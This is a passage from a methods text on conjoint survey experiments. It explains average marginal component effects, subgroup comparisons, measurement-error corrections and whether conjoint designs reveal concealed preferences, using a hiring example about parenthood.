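| Two children against none | −0.4 | 41% | −0.09 |

Here, the ratios between the AMCEs are almost the same as those between the weights, because no attribute is strong enough to determine a choice on its own.

Published AMCEs are often of this size. In Hainmueller and colleagues' study of presidential candidates, being Mormon rather than having no religion lowered a candidate's chance of selection by 14 percentage points. In their immigration study, a college degree raised an applicant's chance of admission by 18 points compared with no formal education. When Bansak and colleagues asked Americans about possible Democratic candidates for 2020, a straight candidate had an advantage of about 4 points over a gay one.

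### Why the AMCE is smaller than the gap within pairs

In the mixed pairs, non-parents win 59% of the time and parents 41%, a gap of 18 points. The AMCE is half of that. One reason is that half the pairs in the table of 2,000 tasks contain two parents or two non-parents, so parenthood can't determine the choice. These pairs bring both marginal means closer to 0.5.

The definition of the AMCE leads to the same result, because it measures the effect of changing one applicant while the opponent stays the same. Having children lowers an applicant's average chance of being chosen from 50% to 41% against a childless opponent and from 59% to 50% against a parent, a loss of 9 points in both cases. The 18-point gap compares the two applicants in a mixed pair with each other, which is like moving the children from one applicant to the other.

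A researcher who forgets this can misread a result by a factor of two. In the earlier example, the non-parents won 560 of the 1,000 mixed pairs, a gap of 12 points (56% minus 44%). The same recruiters would produce an AMCE of 6 points if the software drew each applicant's parenthood independently.

The number of levels in an attribute also limits how large its AMCE can be. If recruiters rejected the parent in every pair that had one parent and one non-parent, the AMCE would be only −0.5, with marginal means of 0.25 and 0.75. An attribute with four equally likely levels can reach 0.75 between its best and worst levels, because the two applicants share a level in a quarter of the pairs rather than half. So if a two-level attribute has a smaller AMCE than a four-level one, part of the difference can come from the number of levels.

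*Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021) argues that researchers use conjoint experiments both to uncover preferences and to estimate an attribute's effect on the chance of selection, and that these purposes need different quantities. The AMCE fits the second purpose. The 41% more directly shows how recruiters choose between a parent and a non-parent, but it is also an average and may not describe most recruiters.

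### Baselines and groups of recruiters

The researcher's choice of baseline is harmless within one group but can mislead when the researcher compares two, as Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, demonstrated with published studies. Suppose that recruiters at small firms dislike long notice periods, while recruiters at large firms don't care:

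| Notice period | Marginal mean, small firms | Marginal mean, large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| One month | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three months | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With two weeks as the baseline, the AMCE of one month's notice is −0.10 at small firms and zero at large ones, so small firms seem to like it less than large firms do. With three months as the baseline, the AMCE is +0.10 at small firms and still zero at large ones, so small firms seem to like it more. The marginal means show that both groups choose applicants with one month's notice equally often. Leeper and colleagues recommend reporting marginal means for such comparisons, along with a single test of whether the groups differ on any level.

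Preferences can differ sharply between groups. In Bansak and colleagues' study, changing a candidate's position from opposing any path to citizenship for unauthorised immigrants to supporting one for all those without a criminal record raised support by 18 points among Democrats and lowered it by 11 among Republicans. Bansak and colleagues warn against calling such a difference an effect of party membership, since nobody assigned respondents to parties. Researchers should record group membership before the choice tasks so that the profiles can't influence it, as Hainmueller and colleagues did by measuring respondents' ethnocentrism at least three weeks earlier.

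### Standard errors

The outcomes for the 4,000 applicants in the cut-down study are correlated in two ways that ordinary standard errors don't account for. Choosing one applicant in a pair means rejecting the other, so their outcomes are perfectly negatively correlated. A recruiter who rejects one parent is also likely to reject the next.

The standard error of the AMCE depends on how much recruiters differ. If 200 recruiters complete ten tasks each, ordinary formulas put it at about 0.016, which is roughly right if all the recruiters have the same weights. But parents would also win 41% of the mixed pairs if 36 recruiters always rejected the parent and the other 164 ignored parenthood. The true standard error would then be about 0.020, because the number of recruiters who always reject parents would vary from sample to sample. Extra tasks would not help much, since even with an unlimited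 number per recruiter, the standard error could not fall below about 0.014.

*Clustered* standard errors allow for this by treating each recruiter's choices as a group that may be correlated in any way. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend them for most surveys, which have at least several hundred respondents. For smaller surveys, they suggest a *block bootstrap*. The researcher draws recruiters at random with replacement, keeps all the choices of each recruiter drawn, recomputes the AMCE, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these estimates is the standard error. The same procedure works for a trade-off rate. Logit weights need clustering for the same reason as the AMCE.

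### The AMCE depends on the other attributes

Suppose the researcher adds a work-sample test to the cut-down study, with scores of 60 or 90 and a weight of 3 on the higher score. Recruiters still give parenthood a weight of −0.4. The applicants' test scores differ in half the pairs, and in those pairs the applicant with the higher score nearly always wins. Parents now win 44.5% of the mixed pairs instead of 41%, and the AMCE shrinks from −0.09 to about −0.055. One study can therefore have a smaller AMCE than another because its other attributes were stronger.

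The AMCE can change even more if the effect of parenthood depends on another attribute. Suppose parenthood lowers the chance of selection by 12 points for applicants who can't work evenings and makes no difference for those who can. If half the applicants can work evenings, the AMCE is −0.06. If nine in ten can, it is about −0.01, ignoring the change in the opponents. Both figures are correct averages, but over different sets of applicants. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai examines this dependence and calls for more attention to the distribution of profiles.

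Hainmueller and colleagues recommend giving all combinations equal weight unless there is a strong reason not to. A researcher can instead match the real population, as Bansak and colleagues partly did by making straight candidates four times as common as gay ones. They note that an even split could have changed the estimated effect of gender. A researcher can also reweight the data afterwards, say to match the applicants a firm gets, provided that every relevant combination had some chance of appearing. Hainmueller and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could choose weights that exaggerate an effect. Fixing the distribution in the preregistration would prevent this.

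Logit weights avoid this dependence only if the model is right. If parenthood matters more for some applicants than for others and the model omits this difference, the estimated weight is also an average that depends on the mix of applicants.

### Assumptions behind both analyses

The estimates assume **no carry-over between tasks**, meaning that a recruiter would make the same choice from a given pair whatever pairs came before or after. Fatigue breaks this assumption, and so does memory, for instance when an outstanding early applicant becomes the standard for the rest. To check, the researcher estimates each AMCE separately by task and tests whether the estimates differ. In Hainmueller and colleagues' immigration study, the penalty for needing an interpreter rather than speaking fluent English ranged from 13 to 19 points over the five tasks, a variation consistent with chance. If the estimates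 differ, those from the first task remain valid because nothing preceded it, but using them alone discards most of the data.

**No profile-order effect.** Swapping the left and right applicants must not change which one the recruiter picks. A habit of choosing one side breaks this assumption, and language models often have such a position bias. Hainmueller and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing AMCEs between the two positions, and found an interpreter penalty of 15 points in one and 17 in the other. This comparison can miss a simple habit. If recruiters click on the left without reading in 20% of tasks, the AMCE of parenthood falls from −0.09 to −0.07 in both positions, so the two estimates still agree. The habit does show in the share of left-hand choices, which rises to 60% when it should be about 50%. In a logit model, a constant for the left-hand profile also detects it.

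**Proper randomisation** requires that the levels an applicant receives be unrelated to how the recruiter would choose, and that every combination in the comparison be possible. A programming error can break this assumption, and so can recruiters abandoning the survey because of the profiles they see, since those who remain are no longer a random group for each profile. The researcher should count how often each level and pair of levels appeared, compare drop-out rates, and test whether the profiles predict any recruiter characteristic that was fixed beforehand. In one such test, Hainmueller and colleagues found that the immigrants' attributes did not predict respondents' ethnocentrism.

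Researchers can deliberately exclude some combinations of attributes and still randomise the rest, but this restricts the comparison, as with age and experience in the hiring study. In the immigration study, some professions required a college education. To estimate the effect of education, the researchers left those professions out, estimated the effect separately within each remaining profession, and averaged the results.

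The researcher can also compare AMCEs between rows to see whether row order mattered. Hainmueller and colleagues' interpreter penalty varied from 10 to 23 points across the nine possible rows. The differences were not statistically significant, but a range that wide is also consistent with a real effect of moderate size. Passing any of these tests is reassuring only if the study was large enough to detect a violation that would matter.

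### Further assumptions of the logit model

Additive weights mean that parenthood subtracts the same 0.4 from every applicant's value. This assumption fails for a recruiter who minds children only when the applicant can't work evenings, or one who rejects everyone with a test score below 70 regardless of their other attributes. Researchers usually check the assumption by adding an *interaction*, an extra weight that applies only when two levels occur together, and seeing whether the model fits better. They can also fit the model to some of the tasks and compare its predictions with the choices in the rest.

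An interaction in percentage points can appear even when the weights are additive, because the logit curve is S-shaped. In the cut-down study, having children has a weight of −0.4 regardless of the opponent, but it lowers an applicant's chance from 50% to 40% against an equally qualified childless opponent and from 79% to 71% against a childless opponent with less experience and a lower degree. In the immigration study, being a doctor rather than a janitor raised the chance of admission by 22 points for immigrants with no plans to work and by a statistically insignificant 7 points for those with a job contract. A difference that large may well reflect how respondents reasoned, and Hainmueller and colleagues suggest a concern about public benefits.

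The model assumes that the random terms are independent and have the same spread for every applicant and every task. They are not independent if recruiters have different tastes, because a recruiter's unmodelled dislike of parents enters the random term each time that recruiter sees a parent. A *mixed logit* deals with this by letting the weights vary between recruiters. The spread changes when recruiters get tired. If all the weights shrink by the same proportion in later tasks, the likely cause is more noise, whereas a change in their ratios suggests that the recruiters' priorities have changed. The exact shape of the distribution usually matters less. A researcher can check this by replacing the Gumbel distribution with a normal one, which gives the *probit model*, and seeing whether the ratios of the weights stay about the same.

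When there are three or more options, the logit model's independence assumption also implies that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. The introduction to choice models in the manual for Stata, a statistics package, discusses this property as the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If applicants A and B each win half the time and a near-copy of A joins them, the model predicts that each of the three will win a third of the time. Real recruiters would probably still choose B about half the time and split the rest between A and the copy. This problem can arise when the researcher adds a "neither" option or uses weights from pairs to predict who would win among a dozen applicants, but not within a plain pair.

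## From an average effect to a claim about people

An AMCE measures how much changing an attribute's level alters applicants' average chance of selection. Readers easily turn it into a claim about recruiters, such as "most recruiters prefer non-parents". Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, found that political scientists often interpret their own results this way, and argued that the AMCE does not support such claims.

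### A minority can determine the sign

Suppose applicants have just two attributes, children (none or two) and experience (two years or ten), and software draws all levels equally often. 40% of recruiters always decide on children and choose the non-parent. The other 60% choose whoever has more experience. They look at children only when experience is equal, and then they choose the parent. In pairs of one parent and one non-parent, the non-parent wins this often:

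| Recruiters | Equal experience | Unequal experience | All mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% who decide on children | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% who decide on experience | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone | 40% | 70% | 55% |

Non-parents win 55% of the mixed pairs, so the AMCE of having no children is +0.05. Yet 60% of the recruiters would rather hire the parent when the applicants are otherwise equal.

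In this design, the AMCE favours non-parents whenever more than a third of recruiters always decide by whether a candidate has children. If the majority compared three two-level attributes before looking at children, ties would be rarer, and just over a ninth of recruiters would be enough. Adding filler attributes to disguise the sensitive one can therefore make it easier for a small group that always decides by that attribute to determine the sign of the AMCE.

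This can also produce a stated-revealed gap even when everyone answers truthfully. If a survey asked these recruiters whom they would hire, all else equal, 60% would name the parent and 40% would name the other candidate. The only recruiters biased against parents are the 40% who would say so, but a researcher who compared the survey result with the AMCE might conclude that recruiters were hiding a bias.

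Real respondents may well decide in this layered way. *Lexicographic Preferences in Candidate Choice* suggests that American voters rank attributes in a hierarchy, often with party at the top. Gender appears in more candidate experiments than any other attribute, and its effect seems negligible. But if voters do use such a hierarchy, they could still have preferences about gender that party usually overrides.

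### Votes, voters and elections

Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on the dispute, reproduces the example that Abramson and colleagues used. Five voters rank four candidates, who are male or female and Republican or Democratic. Three voters care most about party. They prefer Republicans and, within each party, men. The other two care most about gender and prefer women. The example gives different answers to three questions that are easy to confuse:

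| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party? | 3 of 5 |
| How many of the four possible contests between a man and a woman does the man win? | 3 of 4 |
| What share of all the votes in those four contests goes to the man? | 9 of 20, or 45% |

The AMCE reflects the vote totals, so it is negative for men, at −1/15. (Including pairs of identical candidates would make it −0.05.) It is negative because of one contest, in which all five voters prefer the Republican woman to the Democratic man.

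Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied in 2023 that election researchers usually want to know about votes. If the respondents and profiles match the voters and candidates in an election, an attribute's AMCE equals its average effect on a candidate's vote share, however voters' preferences are structured. They point out that most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate, all else equal, but hardly anyone would change their vote because of it. An AMCE near zero would then describe the attribute's electoral importance better than a count of the voters who prefer it.

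Imai observes that the two sides agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only about its usefulness, which depends on the application. He notes that they would have no dispute if there were no interactions, including interactions between attributes and respondents' characteristics. For instance, if all recruiters gave parenthood the same weight, the sign of the AMCE would match each recruiter's preference.

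The AMCE is useful to an applicant with children who applies to many firms, because it describes the average penalty. But a study of undisclosed preferences is usually about the recruiters, and the reply by Bansak and colleagues is weaker there. Abramson and colleagues propose bounds on the share of respondents who prefer a feature. The two-attribute study shows why such bounds can be wide. A recruiter who prefers non-parents chooses them in either 100% or 75% of mixed pairs, depending on which attribute matters more to the recruiter, and one who prefers parents chooses non-parents in either 0% or 25%. If non-parents win 55% of the pairs, the share of recruiters who prefer them could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 73%. With three other attributes instead of one, the range would be 20% to 98%.

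### Ganter's alternative

Flavien Ganter, in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, objects that the AMCE mixes preferences with the composition of the profiles. Suppose applicants with two weeks' notice beat those with one month in 52% of pairs. Against applicants with three months' notice, the two-week applicants win 80% of the time and the one-month applicants 70%. The AMCE of two weeks rather than one month averages over opponents. The advantage is 2 percentage points against an opponent with two weeks' or one month's notice and 10 points against one with three months'. If all three periods are equally common, the AMCE is 0.047. If 80% of applicants have three months' notice, it rises to 0.084, even though recruiters' preferences are the same.

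Ganter's *average component preference* uses only pairs in which the two profiles differ on the attribute. For each level, the researcher takes its win rate against each other level, subtracts 0.5, and averages the results with chosen weights. Two weeks' notice, which wins 52% of pairs against one month and 80% against three months, would score +0.02 and +0.30, or +0.16 on average with equal weights. The researcher can still use the pairwise figures, and the 52% does not depend on how many applicants have three months' notice.

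Ganter reviewed 61 forced-choice studies in six political science journals and found none that asked only how an attribute affects selection. Most asked about preferences, yet nearly all reported AMCEs or quantities derived from them. This mismatch is a good reason to report the pairwise results as well, but the new measure does not solve the problem raised by Abramson and colleagues. For the recruiters in the first example, it is +0.05 for non-parents, the same as the AMCE, because both average over people who care a great deal and people who care very little.

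### Comparing groups

Averages become more informative if the researcher can separate the people who disagree. If the 40% of recruiters who always decide on children all work at small firms and the rest work at large ones, the AMCE of having no children is +0.5 at small firms and −0.25 at large ones. The overall +0.05 is the weighted average of the two. The researcher can see this split only by recording firm size and dividing the recruiters by it, since dividing them by age, for example, might not reveal any difference.

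Leeper and colleagues' marginal means prevent the baseline from distorting such a comparison, but they don't make it more precise. With 200 recruiters and ten tasks each, the standard error of the parenthood AMCE was about 0.016. Splitting the recruiters into two groups of 100 raises it to about 0.023 in each group, and the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.032, twice the original. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% threshold, the true difference would have to be about 0.09, as large as the parenthood effect itself in the cut-down study. Estimating the difference as precisely as the overall AMCE would take four times as many recruiters.

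Large surveys have enough respondents to compare subgroups. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences about regulation, had 14,239 respondents each evaluate nine pairs of proposals. The researchers divided respondents by traits measured beforehand. On seven-point scales, they compared people who scored 1 to 3 with those who scored 5 to 7. Omitting the midpoint makes the contrast clearer, but the result doesn't cover people who scored 4.

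### Estimating one person's preference

Each recruiter also has an individual effect, and *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) expresses the AMCE as the average of these effects over respondents. A researcher who knew every recruiter's effect could count the recruiters who prefer non-parents. But ten tasks contain only about five mixed pairs, so individual effects are hard to estimate.

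Suppose every recruiter has the same mild preference and chooses the non-parent in 59% of mixed pairs. After five such pairs, about a third of them will, by chance, have chosen the parent more often and will seem to prefer parents. With 100 mixed pairs per recruiter, only about 3% would seem to prefer parents, but each recruiter would have to complete around 200 tasks if half the pairs are mixed. Making every pair mixed would halve the number of tasks but draw attention to the children.

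A multilevel model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when that person has made few choices. Suppose recruiters' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points around the group average of 59%. For a recruiter who chose the non-parent five times out of five, the best estimate is about 66%, rather than the raw 100%. Such estimates are reasonable for describing how much recruiters vary, but they are a poor basis for accusing a particular recruiter of bias, since most of the 66% comes from other people's choices.

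Imai says that Abramson and colleagues, working with Anton Strezhnev, used machine learning to estimate the fraction of voters who prefer an attribute. He adds that estimating either this fraction or a candidate's probability of winning requires a model of preferences, since randomisation alone does not identify either quantity.

### When people contradict themselves

The analysis so far assumes that the recruiters' choices accurately record their preferences. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, tested this assumption by repeating eight published studies with new respondents. Each respondent completed five tasks, then saw the first one again with the left and right profiles swapped. Across the eight studies, only 73.0% to 80.7% of respondents chose the same profile both times, even after the researchers excluded those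 who failed an attention check. Random clicking would produce 50%. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

People answer simple questions more consistently than conjoint tasks. In a separate survey, Clayton and colleagues repeated a candidate conjoint and three ordinary questions after about a week. Respondents gave the same answer 79.5% of the time on the conjoint, compared with 86.7% to 97.4% on the ordinary questions.

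To correct for inconsistency, Clayton and colleagues assume that each respondent prefers one of the two profiles but records the wrong one with probability τ, the *swap rate*. Two answers to the same task then agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$r = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \tau = \frac{1-\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

If 75% of the repeated answers agree, τ is 14.6%. This is the smaller of two solutions, and choosing it assumes that people are right more often than wrong.

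Swaps shrink the AMCE. When a change of level would turn a certain rejection into a certain choice, the recorded probability rises only from τ to 1 − τ. Every effect therefore shrinks by the same factor:

$$\text{observed AMCE} = (1-2\tau) \times \text{true AMCE}, \qquad 1-2\tau = \sqrt{2r-1}$$

With 75% agreement, the factor is 0.707, so the corrected parenthood AMCE is −0.09/0.707, or about −0.127. With the lowest and highest agreement rates in the eight studies, it would be −0.133 and −0.115. The correction increases the distance of marginal means from 0.5 by the same proportion.

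The correction increases the standard error by at least the same factor as the estimate, so it does not strengthen a weak result. In a small study, the agreement rate is also uncertain. If 200 recruiters repeat one task each and 75% agree, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 69% to 81%, which puts the corrected AMCE between −0.146 and −0.114. Ratios between AMCEs stay the same because the correction scales every AMCE by the same factor.

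Researchers can estimate agreement even from old data with no repeated task. Clayton and colleagues fitted a line relating how often respondents made the same choice in two tasks to the number of attributes on which the tasks differed, then extended the line to zero differences. In all eight studies, the result was close to the figure from actual repeats. In one study, though, the data contained only pairs of tasks that differed on three to seven attributes, so the estimate depended heavily on the relationship being linear.

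The correction can change comparisons between groups, because some groups may answer less reliably than others. Suppose the AMCE is −0.09 among older recruiters, who give the same answer to a repeated task 80% of the time, and −0.08 among younger recruiters, who give the same answer 65% of the time. The corrected values are −0.116 and −0.146, so the younger recruiters now seem to penalise parents more. Clayton and colleagues often found lower reliability among younger, male and non-white respondents. They compared 1,870 pairs of subgroup AMCEs, and the correction widened the difference in 82.2% of cases, narrowed it in 12.5% and reversed it in 5.3%. In one of the reversals, Republicans appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who were house cleaners before the correction was applied.

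### Error or indecision

The swap model assumes that every respondent has a preference and sometimes chooses against it by mistake. In the earlier example, 100 recruiters choose the non-parent over an equally good parent 60% of the time. If they all lean slightly towards non-parents, 52% of repeated answers agree. The correction then implies that 100% prefer the non-parent, which is true if a slight lean counts as a preference. If 80 recruiters are indifferent and 20 always avoid the parent, 60% of repeated answers agree. Because the model counts the indifferent recruiters' random choices as a mix of true preferences and errors, the correction implies that about 72% prefer the non-parent, when only 20% do.

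In an appendix on possible explanations of inconsistent choices, Clayton and colleagues accept that researchers should not apply the correction if respondents follow a random utility model and make no swaps, because changes in the random term are then part of what people want at that moment. They reject this explanation for most conjoint studies, partly because people in experiments often violate expected utility theory. That is a weak reason, since expected utility is a theory of choice under risk and a random utility model of hiring doesn't depend on it.

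Their experiments on similar and dissimilar profiles are better evidence. Under the logit model with a new random term for each choice, a recruiter in the cut-down study would repeat the choice 50% of the time for two equally valued applicants and 74% of the time for the most unequal pair. Under the swap model, agreement would be the same for both pairs. Clayton and colleagues varied how different the profiles were and found no systematic effect on agreement in realistic designs. But two profiles that look similar to a researcher may differ on the one attribute a respondent cares about, so the comparison could miss a real effect of indecision. In another test, they measured agreement for 48 pairs of news articles in two samples. The correlation between the samples was 0.23, which was not statistically significant, but with so few pairs the result is also compatible with a true correlation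 of 0.4.

Another explanation is *probability matching*, in which someone who favours an option with 60% intensity picks it 60% of the time. Clayton and colleagues argue that their correction still works in this case, and it does for the recruiters who all lean slightly. The correction is less reliable if some people have much stronger preferences than others, because the rate of apparent errors then differs from person to person.

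One could also take the choices at face value, without assuming a truer preference behind them. Clayton and colleagues object that a survey on Wednesday morning could then give very different answers from the same survey on Thursday. That is true of individual answers, but averages are much more stable. The uncorrected AMCEs in Clayton and colleagues' replications closely matched the published ones, with a median within-study correlation of 0.9.

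Whether to correct the estimate therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. If recruiters are as inconsistent at work as in the survey, the uncorrected −0.09 is the better forecast of how often parents will lose out. The corrected −0.127 is a better estimate of what recruiters prefer if most of the inconsistency comes from mistakes. A researcher can check this by showing some recruiters their two conflicting answers and asking whether one was a mistake, although some may say so just to seem consistent.

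### Misreporting in one direction

Random swaps are equally likely in both directions, whereas a recruiter who conceals a bias misreports in only one. Clayton and colleagues mention that their model does not cover social desirability bias, a possible source of error. Suppose recruiters truly prefer the non-parent in 70% of mixed pairs, which makes the AMCE of parenthood −0.20. To appear fair, they consistently choose the parent in about a tenth of the pairs where they prefer the non-parent, which lowers the non-parents' share to 62.7%. Random swaps at a rate of 14.6% then reduce it to 59%, and the observed AMCE is −0.09.

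Repeated tasks would reveal the random swaps but not the concealment, because a recruiter who conceals a preference consistently gives the same false answer both times. The correction gives −0.127 and misses the remaining 0.073. If *b* is the shift caused by consistent concealment, the observed AMCE is (1 − 2τ)(true AMCE + *b*), and dividing by 1 − 2τ does not remove *b*.

Concealment that varies from one task to the next would lower agreement, but the correction would still treat those disagreements as errors in both directions. If the recruiters decided separately in each task whether to hide their preference, and made no other errors, agreement in the mixed pairs would be about 87%. The corrected AMCE would be about −0.15, still short of −0.20.

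## Does the design uncover what people conceal?

If a recruiter hides a preference the same way every time, repeating the task cannot reveal it. A conjoint experiment can reveal it only if the design removes the recruiter's reason to hide it. Many researchers choose the method hoping it does this, but few have tested whether it does, because a proper test requires people whose hidden preferences are already on record.

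### Quiz teammates and body weight

Caruso and colleagues' study of Bulgarian students choosing trivia teammates looks like a clear success. The teammates varied in education (three levels), IQ (82, 93 or 104), experience of the game (none, some or much) and weight (thin or overweight, as shown in a photograph). The students rated 24 pairs of teammates on a nine-point scale, then rated 24 single teammates from 0 to 100, and then said how important each attribute had been.

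| | Education | IQ | Experience | Weight (photograph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance inferred from pairs | 19% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| Importance inferred from single teammates | 19% | 26% | 30% | 25% |
| Reported importance, 1 to 9 | 4.95 | 6.40 | 5.24 | 2.48 |

The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The analysis measures an attribute's importance by taking the gap between its best-liked and least-liked levels and comparing it with the gaps for the other attributes. The gap can't be negative, so even a student who ignored the photographs would appear to give them some importance, because random variation in the ratings would make one photograph score highest. Random variation also tends to produce a larger gap for the photographs, because there were four of them but only three levels of every other attribute. If a student had rated all the teammates at random, the photographs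 would have received about 32% of the importance on average, and each of the other attributes about 23%.

The students did not rate at random, since the importance of the photographs to each student correlated at 0.71 between the two sets of ratings. But the photographs showed a thin woman, a thin man, an overweight woman and an overweight man, so a student who wanted a woman on the team would have added to the supposed importance of weight in both sets.

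Comparing the two thin faces with the two overweight ones is more convincing, because it averages over the sexes. In the pairs, 73% of students preferred thin teammates, compared with 61% in the single ratings. Caruso and colleagues had made a thin and an overweight version of each face and showed each group of students a different version, so the result can't be due to a face that happened to look clever.

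The 11 IQ points come from this same comparison. The preference for thin over overweight faces was 56% as large as the preference for an IQ of 104 over one of 82 in the pairs, and 48% as large in the single ratings. Multiplying these percentages by the 22-point IQ difference gives 12.3 and 10.5 points, or 11.4 on average. But other students judged the thin faces to weigh 140 pounds on average and the overweight ones 237, a difference of 97 pounds. If the preference were proportional to the difference in weight, a 30-pound difference between teammates would matter only as much as about 3.5 IQ points.

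So the students did prefer thin teammates, and they did report that weight hardly mattered. It is less clear that they were concealing anything. A student with a mild preference could honestly give it a 2 out of 9. Reported and inferred importance were only weakly correlated for weight, at 0.25 and 0.17 in the two sets of ratings, but the figures for education were 0.15 and 0.23, and nobody has much reason to hide a preference for educated teammates. (Many students were unfamiliar with the degrees, which Bulgaria had only recently introduced.)

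Caruso and colleagues lean towards the view that the students did not know their own preference. They suggest that students may have changed their reasons from one pair to the next. For example, a student might pick a thin teammate who has played often and decide that experience matters most. In the next pair, the thin teammate has never played but has a master's degree, and now the degree seems decisive. The student has a respectable reason each time and never notices the preference for thin teammates. If this is right, the other attributes hid the preference from the students as well as from the researchers.

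### Taking the cover away

Direct answers and conjoint results may also differ because the two kinds of question differ in more than privacy. Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto raise this objection to earlier work in *Supplementary Materials for “Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?”*. In some earlier studies, respondents were less supportive of equal pay for women, or more tolerant of unethical business practices, when they judged invented cases than when they answered directly. The earlier researchers concluded that the cases had drawn out more honest attitudes, but a change of format can shift answers for other reasons.

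Horiuchi and colleagues therefore compared conjoint designs with each other. Their first study concerned athletic shoes. The sensitive attribute was whether a shoe used eco-friendly materials, since some people exaggerate how much they care about the environment. The control attribute was gel cushioning, about which nobody has a reason to lie. Each respondent saw 20 pairs of shoes and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to buy each one. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to four groups:

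| Group | Always differs within the pair | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eco-friendly materials | Identical |
| 2 | Eco-friendly materials | Random |
| 3 | Gel cushioning | Identical |
| 4 | Gel cushioning | Random |

Respondents in group 1 compare shoes that differ only in their materials, so the purpose of the question is plain and they cannot attribute a preference for the ordinary shoe to anything else. Group 2 completes a normal conjoint experiment, in which other attributes also vary and give respondents cover for their choices. If people exaggerate their concern for the environment when they lack this cover, the AMCE of eco-friendly materials should be larger in group 1.

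It should be larger in group 1 anyway, however, because respondents there have nothing else to go on. Horiuchi and colleagues call this the *design effect*, and groups 3 and 4 serve to measure it. Write *S* for the AMCE of the sensitive attribute and *C* for that of the control attribute. The reduction in social desirability bias is then

$$(S_{\text{identical}} - S_{\text{random}}) - (C_{\text{identical}} - C_{\text{random}})$$

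If the effect of eco-friendly materials were 1.3 points larger without cover and the effect of gel were 0.9 points larger, the difference of 0.4 points would be the exaggeration that the cover removed. This subtraction is valid only if forced attention increases both effects equally, which Horiuchi and colleagues describe as an important assumption.

They also had to find people who might exaggerate. In a survey a week earlier, they had asked respondents five questions about the environment and used a short scale to measure how much people try to make a good impression. They excluded anyone who chose the most anti-environmental answer to any of the five questions, since those people evidently did not mind admitting such views, and anyone who scored low on the impression scale. This left 1,444 of the 3,074 respondents for the main analysis. Some of the 1,444 must have genuinely liked eco-friendly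 shoes, so the average reduction in this group should understate the reduction among those who did exaggerate.

In the published article, Horiuchi and colleagues estimate that the full conjoint design could reduce the bias by an amount equal to about two-thirds of the AMCE, both in this study and in a second one about politicians. They call the results exploratory and somewhat sensitive to the choice of statistical model.

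The other 1,630 respondents provide a check on the main assumption. They supposedly had nothing to hide, so a difference between the attributes in this group would suggest that forced attention affects them unequally. Horiuchi and colleagues report these AMCEs, in points on the rating scale:

| | Others identical | Others random | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-friendly materials | 1.47 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
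| Gel cushioning | 1.27 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 3.2 |

The two differences are 0.13 apart before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.39. This interval is consistent with equal design effects, but also with a substantial violation, since it includes 0.32, two-thirds of the 0.48 in the table.

The last column raises another doubt, because forced attention may multiply an attribute's effect instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If so, an attribute with a larger effect would show a larger increase even if everyone were honest. Both effects roughly tripled among these respondents, so multiplication fits at least as well as addition. The distinction matters because Horiuchi and colleagues found a significant result when they compared differences, but not when they compared ratios, which was the comparison they had registered.

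Other checks were more reassuring. The estimated reduction showed no clear trend over the 20 tasks, which might have appeared if respondents had grown bored with nearly identical shoes. Among people who gave the most anti-environmental answer to at least three of the five questions, the effect of eco-friendly materials was −0.20 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The direct questions had therefore identified people who did not care for such shoes.

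### A scandal and the prospect of an interview

The second study kept the same attribute and varied the social pressure. Respondents rated pairs of candidates for Congress, some of whom faced a sexual harassment scandal. Within each pair, either the scandal was the only difference or seven other attributes varied too. Before the ratings, a random half of the respondents read that the researchers might invite them to discuss their answers in a face-to-face interview, and had to say whether they were interested. Horiuchi and colleagues expected this to make people rate scandal-hit candidates more harshly than they really felt. The respondents who read nothing about an interview show how much the design alone changes the ratings, so there is no need to assume that two different attributes behave alike.

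The AMCEs of the scandal for the whole sample were:

| | Scandal the only difference | Other attributes random |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of an interview | −2.63 | −2.17 |
| Possible interview | −2.69 | −2.21 |

The prospect of an interview made almost no difference in either design. In the registered primary analysis, the estimated reduction in bias was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about 0.3 points either side. The researchers concluded that most respondents did not find the subject sensitive, presumably because they were happy to condemn harassment to anyone.

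The researchers then looked for the minority who did respond to pressure. They used a machine-learning method called a *causal forest* to predict, from each respondent's characteristics, how strongly the prospect of an interview would affect their ratings, and kept the 10% with the strongest predicted response. The two-thirds reduction in this study comes from that group. Each prediction left out the respondent's own answers, which rules out the most obvious circularity of picking people because their answers happened to fit.

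The estimated reduction was still larger when the researchers used more flexible settings for the prediction. Three other algorithms also produced a reduction, but its size varied considerably among them. Horiuchi and colleagues argue that a rigid model would miss a small group with an unusual mix of characteristics. That is reasonable, but an overly flexible model can also fit noise.

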